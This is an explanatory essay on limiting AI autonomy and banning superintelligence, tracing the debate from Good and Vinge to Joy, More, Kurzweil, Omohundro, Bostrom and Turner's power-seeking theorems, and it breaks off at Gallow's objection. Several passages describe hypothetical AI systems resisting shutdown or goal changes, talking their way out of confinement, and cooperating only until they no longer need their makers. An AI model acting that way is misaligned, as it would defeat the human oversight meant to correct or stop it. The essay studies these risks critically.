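# The case for limiting AI autonomy and against building superintelligence

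## What limited autonomy and superintelligence mean

Two proposals for restraining artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together, and campaigners sometimes present them as a single demand. The first would limit how much AI systems may do on their own by keeping them under human control, so that a person decides, approves or can at least stop what they do. The second would limit how intelligent AI systems may be, so that nobody builds artificial agents far more intelligent than people.

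*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build "semi-autonomous" systems, which leave some control with people, rather than fully autonomous ones. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. This is a conditional prohibition, because it would end once those conditions were met.

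### Agents and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, usually with software tools. For example, an agent told to book a dental appointment might check the person's calendar, open the dentist's website, pick a free slot and fill in the form. A chatbot that only explains how to book the appointment is not an agent.

Many people use the word "agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. Mitchell and colleagues found vendors applying the word to products that answer a single prompt and stop. At the other extreme, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper,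 Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as working "with little to no human oversight". Under that definition, a closely supervised system would hardly count as an agent, so it helps to distinguish agency from autonomy.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding on or approving them. An email assistant might draft a reply and leave it in a folder, ask for approval before sending it, or answer the whole night's mail while its owner sleeps. These arrangements differ in what the assistant is permitted to do, even if it writes equally well in all three.

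In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a deliberate decision by developers and separate it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. They say they use "intention" loosely, to mean whatever prompts the action, without assuming an inner life. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. An agent that has a browser, a code editor and a file system but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

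Feng and colleagues measure an agent's autonomy by how involved its "user" is, but that user may be another AI system. An agent that asks a second program for permission at every step would therefore count as low in autonomy, even though no person had decided anything. Low autonomy in this sense is not enough for human control, which depends on decisions by people.

At full autonomy, no person decides, approves or can reliably stop what the system does. Researchers have proposed several numbered scales of autonomy with this level at the top. On the scale from Mitchell and colleagues, a system at the top level can write and run its own code beyond the constraints its developers set, and so could override human control. A developer might deliberately give a system that freedom, but a system might also end up beyond control without anybody wanting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*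 reserves the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A capable office worker can do the accounts, write a difficult letter, and learn a new booking system. An AGI would have that breadth, whereas a navigation app or a spam filter has only one skill.

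Researchers define "matches people" in several ways. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard. They divide cognition into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, test each with adapted versions of psychological tests for people, and give each a tenth of the total score. A system that scored 100% would be an AGI. They leave out physical skills, and they compare the system with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) discusses this definition alongside others, including one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says an AGI can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The paper rejects all definitions of this kind, partly out of doubt that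 human cognition is general.

The important disagreement here is about whether AGI must be autonomous. *The Singapore Consensus* glossary defines AGI as a system that does most cognitive work as well as humans, and adds that this implies a highly autonomous system. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues has no such implication. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychometric approach omits autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether good performance in response to prompts is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "self-sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they allow that such strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. So a proposal to "stop AGI" might be aimed at ability or at independence, depending on which definition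 is meant.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in medicine, law, engineering and negotiation all at once. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential definition of it as an intellect that greatly surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, among them social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. A system that excelled at mathematics and physics but misjudged people would fall short of his standard. The Future of Life Institute uses a similar threshold, AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

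Both definitions describe performance. Neither has a condition about what the system may do without permission.

### Four cases

Intelligence and autonomy can vary separately. Feng and colleagues observe that a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, and can let a much weaker one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Pairing high or low intelligence with high or low autonomy gives four cases.

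| Case | Intelligence | Autonomy | Would supporters of limited autonomy object? | Would supporters of a superintelligence ban object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple weapon that selects its own targets | Low | High | Yes | No |
| A superintelligent system that only answers questions | Very high | Minimal | No | Depends on the wording of the ban |
| A superintelligent agent acting freely | Very high | High | Yes | Yes |
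| A modest assistant that asks before each step | Modest | Low | No | No |

A drone that circles over a road and attacks any vehicle whose outline matches a stored pattern is autonomous but far from superintelligent. Its software may be cruder than the photo search on a phone, and it could not hold a conversation or plan a journey. Supporters of limited autonomy object to it because no person chooses the target. Mitchell and colleagues discuss weapons that engage targets without meaningful human control as a case that raises questions of accountability and moral responsibility. A ban on superintelligence would not cover the drone, so someone who supports only the ban but also opposes the drone needs another argument against it.

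The drone does not write its own code, so it would not reach the top of Mitchell and colleagues' technical scale. It may not even meet their definition of an agent, which requires software that makes plans suited to the context. If limits on autonomy are to cover simple weapons, they have to depend on whether a human makes the decision, not on how sophisticated the program is.

In the literature, "tool AI" means AI that answers or computes on request and takes no actions of its own towards a goal. A system that only answers questions is an extreme form of it. Such a system could give better answers than any specialist in every subject and still do nothing before a question arrives or after replying. People would read its answers and decide whether to use them. Supporters of limited autonomy would not object to it, at least as long as people really were making the decisions.

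Supporters of a ban could permit or forbid this system, depending on the rule they choose. The rule "build no *agents* far smarter than humans" would permit it, because it is not an agent. A rule that follows the Future of Life Institute's definition would forbid it, because it outperforms everyone on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Institute's preamble contrasts superintelligence with "innovative AI tools", which may suggest that its drafters were thinking of something more active, but the definition is based on performance and does not mention acting. Neither rule would cover a system that was superb at only one subject, such as protein structure.

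Both groups object to the freely acting agent, such as a system that runs a business better than any human team could, with access to the bank accounts, authority to hire people, and nobody signing off. If a person must approve every payment and contract, and understands the proposals well enough to refuse them, the objection about autonomy is mostly met. The objection about superintelligence remains, since the system is as intelligent as before. If the business is instead run by a program no cleverer than an average clerk, again without approvals, the ban on superintelligence no longer applies, but software is still moving money and signing contracts with no person in charge. The two claims are therefore independent, in that meeting one objection does not meet the other.

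The last example is a modest assistant that proposes a calendar entry and waits for the user's approval. Neither group objects to it, though it still carries risks. Mitchell and colleagues list some that are present at every level of autonomy, such as false statements by the underlying language model.

### Transhumanism, enhancement and replacement

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a loosely defined movement interested in radically longer healthy lives, the end of unnecessary suffering, and greater intellectual, physical and emotional capacities. It also lists the possible creation of superintelligent machines among the movement's themes. Transhumanists seem unlikely to resist greater intelligence, because they regard limited intelligence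 as a problem to solve and do not accept "it is unnatural" as a reason to leave the problem alone. *The Transhumanist Declaration*, the statement of principles of the international organisation Humanity+, extends moral concern to "any future artificial intellects". A transhumanist who opposes superintelligence must therefore object to something other than its intelligence.

One possible distinction is between enhancing existing people and creating a separate, superior agent. Suppose a treatment doubles a woman's memory and speeds up her reasoning. She is still the same person, with the same past, relationships and obligations, and, at least at first, the same aims. If a company instead builds a superintelligent agent, it creates a new party that is more capable than any person and whose aims depend on how its makers designed and trained it.

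Enhancing people and building superintelligence also raise different questions of consent. The *Declaration* favours giving people wide personal choice over "how they enable their lives", with examples such as memory aids, life extension and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. A person who takes a memory treatment chooses mainly for herself, whereas a company that builds an agent able to outthink everyone makes a choice for everyone. So a transhumanist can consistently want every human being to become far more intelligent and want nobody to build such an agent. Concern for artificial intellects doesn't oblige anyone to build one either, since we can owe a being decent treatment once it exists without having had a duty to create it.

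Definitions of superintelligence do not always distinguish enhanced humans from AI. Bostrom's leaves open how a superintelligence is implemented, so a human brain improved far enough might qualify. Some cases fall in between, such as an implant that starts by helping its wearer to reason and ends by making the decisions. Whether that counts as enhancement depends on whose judgement determines those decisions.

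"Replacement" is also ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues use "replacement AI" for systems that would replace people at work by doing almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. People who speak of superintelligence as humanity's successor mean a broader replacement, in which artificial minds would take over the leading role in deciding what happens next.

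Transhumanists can be found in more than one of the main camps on AI, which are these:

- Those who would limit autonomy only want people to keep control over what AI systems do, whatever the systems' intelligence, and both Mitchell and colleagues and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argue for a limit of this kind.
- Those who would ban superintelligence, at least until it meets conditions such as proof of safety, include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).
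- Those who would build superintelligence with safeguards think its benefits are worth pursuing and expect safety research and oversight to keep the risks acceptable.
- Those who welcome superintelligence as a successor would count it as a good outcome, or at least no tragedy, if artificial minds one day took humanity's place.

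## 1965 to 2005: first warnings and the dispute over giving up a technology

The best-known early argument about superintelligence came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good wanted superintelligence built quickly, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

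### Good's intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. That is close to what people now call superintelligence. His argument runs as follows, with the third step left implicit:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person can.
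3. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design something better than itself.
4. The better machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind.

Some of these steps are more secure than others. Good's machine outdoes any single person, but thousands of people may have worked on building it, and the machine might not design better than all of them together. Running many copies of it might close that gap. The repetition in the fourth step is harder to defend. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, with each gain half the last. The machine would keep improving but level off about a fifth above where it started. Good's passage contains no argument that the gains would stay large enough for an explosion.

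Good considered one obstacle, from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought that even a selfish machine could gradually improve itself instead.

The argument does not require the machine to act alone. It could give each design to people, who would decide whether to build it. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible in principle even if a person approves every generation, though after a few rounds that person would no longer understand the plans.

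Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because it relies on the machine to supply the method for controlling it. People would need that method most if the machine were not docile, and then they would have no reason to trust what it told them. The best defence of Good is that checking a method can be easier than inventing one, so people might verify a proposal they could never have thought of, as long as they could still understand it.

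Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. A docile first machine would therefore give little protection unless it passed its docility on. Six years earlier, in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not explain how to do it.

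Good later changed his mind about the opening line. The writer James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

### Vinge on prisons, rules and bans

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had reached a similar view of competition five years earlier. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

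Vinge discussed two safeguards that he attributed to the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. One was to confine the machine physically and examine its results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being held by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour's meeting among the captors would give the prisoner more than a century to think. Vinge had little doubt that such a prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

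This argument is strong against captors who act on advice they can't fully check, and weaker against those who accept only answers they can check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program verifies line by line. But a machine restricted to such answers would be worth much less to its owners, who would be tempted to ask it for more.

Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one. He dismissed bans for the same reason. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Both arguments are predictions about human rivalry and are much weaker if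 each rival can see that the others are complying, but Vinge did not consider how rivals might do that.

His alternative was intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more intelligent instead of building a separate mind. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, designing software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and connecting nerves to electronics, at first for artificial limbs and for people disabled by strokes. He expected this to be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. He did not want to cut AI research, though.

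Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also clearly safer, but he admitted that he had not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved over millions of years to be competitive, and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign. This is awkward for transhumanists who favour enhancement but oppose building a superior agent, because a vastly enhanced person could be as hard to restrain as a machine.

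### Joy's case for relinquishment

Vinge thought that nobody could stop the technology. Seven years later Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that people had to try. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) proposed relinquishment, the decision not to develop a technology because of its dangers. He had genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in mind.

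Joy's argument begins with self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a microscopic robot might copy itself. If a device and all its copies each made one new copy every hour, there would be more than 16 million of them after a day, given enough material. Joy also expected that individuals or small groups would be able to use the new technologies to cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, but he thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials.

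Joy then considered possible defences. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would work like an immune system for the living world. Joy replied that nothing could stop it from attacking the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats. He also rejected leaving Earth, because it would abandon most people and the danger might follow those who left. Having ruled out these defences, he proposed limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

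This argument applies less directly to robots than to germs. Joy claimed that once an intelligent robot exists, a robot that makes improved copies of itself is only a small step away, and he thought there might be enough computing power for an intelligent robot by 2030. He also worried that people might give up control without any machine seizing it. He took this worry from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and whose actions Joy called murderous and criminally insane. In Kaczynski's scenario, people hand over one decision after another because the machines get better results. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This is an argument against machine autonomy even if the machines are not hostile and cannot copy themselves.

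Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was biological weapons. He wrote that the United States unilaterally gave up developing them because they would take enormous effort to create and rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them. The same reasoning applies to software, which can cost a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy. But the precedent is a weaker model for a worldwide ban than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly continued a very large weapons programme, and the convention has no inspectors to detect such violations. Joy did recognise that verification would be difficult. He expected it to require inspection on an unprecedented scale and engineers willing to report their employers, and he conceded that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action.

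### The replies from More and Kurzweil

Max More, a philosopher who led a transhumanist organisation called the Extropy Institute, replied within weeks with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would not agree to forgo technologies that offered them wealth, medicine and military power, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If responsible people alone gave up the technologies, he argued, they would disarm themselves and leave the technologies to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

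The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy had started Joy worrying, was more conciliatory. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he expected a ban on a broad field such as nanotechnology to push the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. He also thought such a ban would prevent the development of treatments for cancer and other diseases, because the same research produces the benefits and the dangers.

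Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous designs while continuing research in the rest of the field. For example, nanotechnologists might agree never to build anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Or they might build devices that have to fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Max More also accepted voluntary restraint of this kind. Joy had asked to limit the technologies that are "too dangerous", so the two sides were arguing partly about how broad the limits should be, as Kurzweil observed. Kurzweil's examples all concern nanotechnology, however. He asked whether superintelligent robots would stay friendly but proposed no design rule for them.

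More argued that relinquishment would need oppressive enforcement, which would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He listed ways earlier rulers had suppressed knowledge, from burning books to state control of science. He left the fuller argument, that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail, to a separate response. Kurzweil does not raise the objection about oppressive enforcement in *Promise and Peril*, and his own list of protections includes computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

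How serious More's charge is depends on what it takes to build the technology. Inspectors can police a technology that requires an enormous plant by watching the plant, but if anyone with the right training can build it in a small laboratory, the authorities have to watch everyone with that training. Joy insisted that small groups could build the technologies he feared, which makes the charge more serious against his proposal than against a ban on something that only a few large organisations could build. Modern proposals to prohibit superintelligence raise the same question of who could build it. But Joy's premise is also a problem for his critics, because a defence against something that anyone can build has to work every time, and Kurzweil's surveillance would have to reach as many people as Joy's inspections.

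Neither reply really answers Joy on defence. Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, and estimated that the damage they did was less than 0.1% of the benefit from the computers and networks that carried them. He granted that these viruses don't kill people, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator. That may be true, but programmers learned to stop viruses through thousands of attacks, and people could not learn that way from a replicator that destroyed most life the first time.

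More's main answer to AI was that people should merge with it. By absorbing each advance into their bodies and organisations, they would avoid an "us-versus-them situation". He also wanted more thought about ways to limit "runaway independent superintelligent AI", though he did not say what the limits might be. He therefore accepted that an independent superintelligence was dangerous, but he opposed any global attempt to prevent one.

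The dispute was partly about values. More called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and argued that Joy's proposal would prolong it. (Bostrom has since tried to calculate the losses from such a delay.) More also wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might still be the wrong choice, because he found mere survival inadequate. A person can reasonably take that view of her own life, but accepting a risk of extinction on behalf of billions of people who haven't agreed to it is much harder to justify.

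Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that nobody could make the judgements Joy wanted. In the excerpts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If people can't answer that with hindsight, he argued, they can't decide in advance which technologies to give up. This is a good objection to banning a technology whose harms and benefits are close. It has less force where the feared harm is extinction, which is clearly worse than the alternatives, though its likelihood is hard to estimate.

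### The precautionary and proactionary principles

In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More turned his side of the dispute into a general rule. It grew out of an online meeting the Extropy Institute held in 2004, and he wrote it as a rival to the precautionary principle, which environmental treaties had made influential.

A precautionary argument holds that possible grave and irreversible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proven the harm. The precautionary principle turns that reasoning into a rule for regulators, and it has several versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which More quotes, contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of the late 1990s, which he also quotes, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment,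 serious or not, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

More complained that people applying the principle consider the worst a new technology could do and ignore the harm of going without it. If people had applied it widely in the past, he argued, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. His own principle puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It requires decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, deal with known threats before hypothetical ones, and consider restrictions only where the potential harm has "both significant probability and severity". Any restriction must be proportionate, and decision-makers must set a date to reconsider it.

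An example shows where the two principles differ. Suppose a company wants to let an AI system redesign and retrain itself for a month without anyone approving the changes. The company expects the improved system to deliver a group of medicines two years sooner and save 10 million lives. Some researchers warn that the system might escape human control and kill everyone, but they cannot prove it.

- **Wingspread:** The company may not start until it has shown that the process is safe. In effect this is a conditional prohibition.
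- **Rio:** The missing proof is no excuse for doing nothing. Regulators should take measures that are worth their cost, such as requiring a person to approve each round of changes, and they need not ban the project.
- **Proactionary:** The critics have to make their case, and regulators have to weigh it against the lives that the medicines would save.

The proactionary principle's recommendation depends heavily on the probabilities. With a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives, far more than the 10 million saved, so a consistent follower of More should also hold back. With a chance of one in 100,000, the expected loss is 80,000 lives, and the same reasoning favours going ahead. The Wingspread rule forbids both projects because the company has not shown that the process is safe in either case. So the two principles can agree when a risk is large and well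 supported, but they disagree when it is small or when nobody can estimate it.

People dispute the estimates for superintelligence, so the burden of proof may decide the matter. More's text gives priority to immediate and more certain threats, which lowers the priority of a hypothetical loss of control, but also to irreversible harms over temporary ones, which raises it. More preferred to handle side effects through "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition". That is sensible for a pesticide, but nobody could compensate for extinction. The Wingspread rule has the opposite weakness. No one may ever be able to prove that a superintelligent system is safe, so a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

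### What the Transhumanist Declaration says about risk

The *Transhumanist Declaration*, drafted by an international group in 1998, does not adopt More's rule. It says that it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions, but also tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. The version that Humanity+ adopted in 2009 emphasizes danger more. It acknowledges realistic scenarios in which people lose most or all of what they value, and makes reducing existential risks an urgent priority.

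Neither version forbids machines more intelligent than people. But an objection to *unnecessary* prohibitions leaves room for necessary ones, and the drafters wanted a society able to carry out responsible decisions, which could include a decision to wait. Someone who signed the *Declaration* could support a conditional ban on superintelligence or start building it, but would be expected to take the risk seriously in either case.

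### Terrans and Cosmists

Hugo de Garis was an Australian researcher who had spent years trying to build artificial brains in electronic hardware. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that the question of whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people would dominate 21st-century politics and end in a war that killed billions. He called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and thought of them as godlike.

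He named the two sides Terrans and Cosmists. The Terrans, whose concern is the Earth and its people, would forbid artilects. They reason that nobody can guarantee how such machines would treat humanity, so the only way to remove the risk is never to build them. The Cosmists would accept a risk to humanity in order to build artilects, which they see, with something like religious feeling, as the next stage in the development of intelligence in the universe.

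In de Garis's account, the Terrans have to go to war while artilects are still under development, because they can no longer win once the machines exist. The Cosmists can foresee this and will arm themselves. Weapons will by then be so destructive that the war will kill billions.

The timing problem is real, but for the prediction to come true, each side would also have to gain control of armies and refuse every compromise, including inspections, a temporary ban, or limits on what the machines may do. De Garis also discussed people who would turn themselves into artilects by adding artificial parts to their brains, which resembles the merging that More and Kurzweil hoped for. He expected the Terrans to see these people as a threat too. But these people might just as easily blur the line between the camps, since many families would have members in both.

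De Garis presented the Terrans' fears so sympathetically that a reader could mistake him for one of them. He admitted to being torn, and he feared for the generations who would have to live through the war. But he had continued his own brain-building research, and he ultimately sided with the Cosmists, wanting artilects built even though he expected the war. His forecast is separate from his preference, so a person could accept the Terran case against artilects and still think the war unlikely.

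## 2006 to 2019: why a capable agent might resist control, and whether tools are safer

The Terrans have no guarantee about artilects, which is a reason for caution but does not explain why a machine would work against its makers. In the years that followed, several researchers argued that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Their argument does not assume hostility, pride or a fear of death.

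### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. He developed it in a conference presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The argument runs as follows:

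1. The robot takes whichever actions it expects to serve its goal best. It does not matter whether its makers used neural networks or some other method.
2. A better chess algorithm would help in every later game, so the robot has a reason to improve its own software.
3. A careless change might alter its goal. The robot therefore has a reason to study its own design and to state its goal exactly, as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score.
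4. If somebody changed the goal to include checkers, the robot would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist changes to its goal.
5. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it.
6. Extra computing power and money would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them. Nothing in its goal counts against theft.

Omohundro extended the fifth step to murder. If the robot expects its maker to keep trying to unplug it, killing him would serve its goal, and a goal that mentions only chess gives it no reason not to. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the point about unplugging while very smart people kept arguing against it.

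The chess program on a phone does none of these things, however well it plays, because its only possible actions are chess moves and its calculations cover only the board. Omohundro's argument applies only if the robot also represents the plug and the person reaching for it, can interfere with them, and has a goal that extends to future games. Limits on autonomy affect the second condition, since a robot that can only print its moves has few ways to protect its plug.

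Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to become more consistent. He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He thought a machine able to inspect its own design would remove all such weaknesses, even those nobody had exploited yet. Bostrom later doubted this, because an agent that rarely meets anyone trying to exploit it loses little by keeping some inconsistencies.

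Omohundro thought it was hopeless to try to stop an AI from improving itself. Engineers might block its access to its own code or make it averse to changing itself, but it could then build a second machine to run the improved program. He wanted designers to give such systems cooperative goals, and he wanted laws and enforcement like those that restrain dangerous people, but he did not propose a ban.

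### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that nobody should count on a machine able to outwit its makers also being wise enough not to harm them. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

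By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner and book all his painful operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom argues similarly that a machine might plan superbly but be unable to understand objective moral truths, even if such truths exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them.

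Orthogonality is a claim about which agents are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build. Bostrom suspected that a superintelligence that cares only about pi would be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That looks less obvious now that developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a detailed model of what people value. But a system can model human values accurately without pursuing them, as a skilled con artist does.

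The thesis should trouble people who would welcome superintelligence as humanity's successor. If a superintelligent successor might use a galaxy's resources to calculate digits of pi, its intelligence alone is no reason to welcome it.

Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, generalises Omohundro's argument. It holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue a means without one, as people do when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

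Bostrom allowed for exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy pursues the goal. An agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from more intelligence of its own. An agent might even change its goals deliberately, for example by making itself value keeping promises so that others will trust it.

A modest goal does not always remove the problem. Suppose an agent has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it may be 99% sure that it counted correctly. A second check might raise that to 99.9%, and a third to 99.99%. Each check adds less than the last, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it has a reason to keep checking and to acquire resources for more checks. A designer could prevent this by having the agent stop once it is 99% sure. The problem in this example therefore comes from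 the lack of a stopping point, and many goals may lack one.

Bostrom also concluded that an agent's good behaviour in the laboratory would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed people, because it might cooperate only while cooperation served its goal. A pi-calculating agent that depended on its makers for electricity, for example, would have a reason to be helpful until it could get electricity without them.

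### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Critics replied that these arguments projected human ambitions onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

The model of the world is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

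Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power of a state by averaging, over many possible reward functions, how much reward an optimal agent could collect from that state onwards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

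Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent can only remain in the shutdown state, which is worth 1/2 on average. If it could choose between two states and stay in the better one, its expected reward would be 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states, it would be 9/10. An agent with more options therefore has more power in this sense.

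The main results are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it settle in one of three other states. Take four different rewards and assign them to the four states in every possible order. Shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements, and staying on is optimal in the other three quarters. If there were 999 other states, shutdown would be optimal in one arrangement in a thousand.

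Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set plus extra outcomes, more ways of arranging the rewards favour the larger set. Shutdown usually belongs to the smaller set, because it is a single state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, although most of them do not resemble the game's score.

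These results answer the charge of projecting human ambitions, because the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and not from any human-like instinct in the agent. But Turner and colleagues caution that real-world agents usually see only part of their surroundings and rarely learn optimal behaviour, and they say the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Counting arrangements also treats them all alike, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. An agent can also keep its options open without taking anything from people, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when seeking power, as they define it, would disempower others.

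### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires would be drawn at random from all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to ask what such an agent would probably do.

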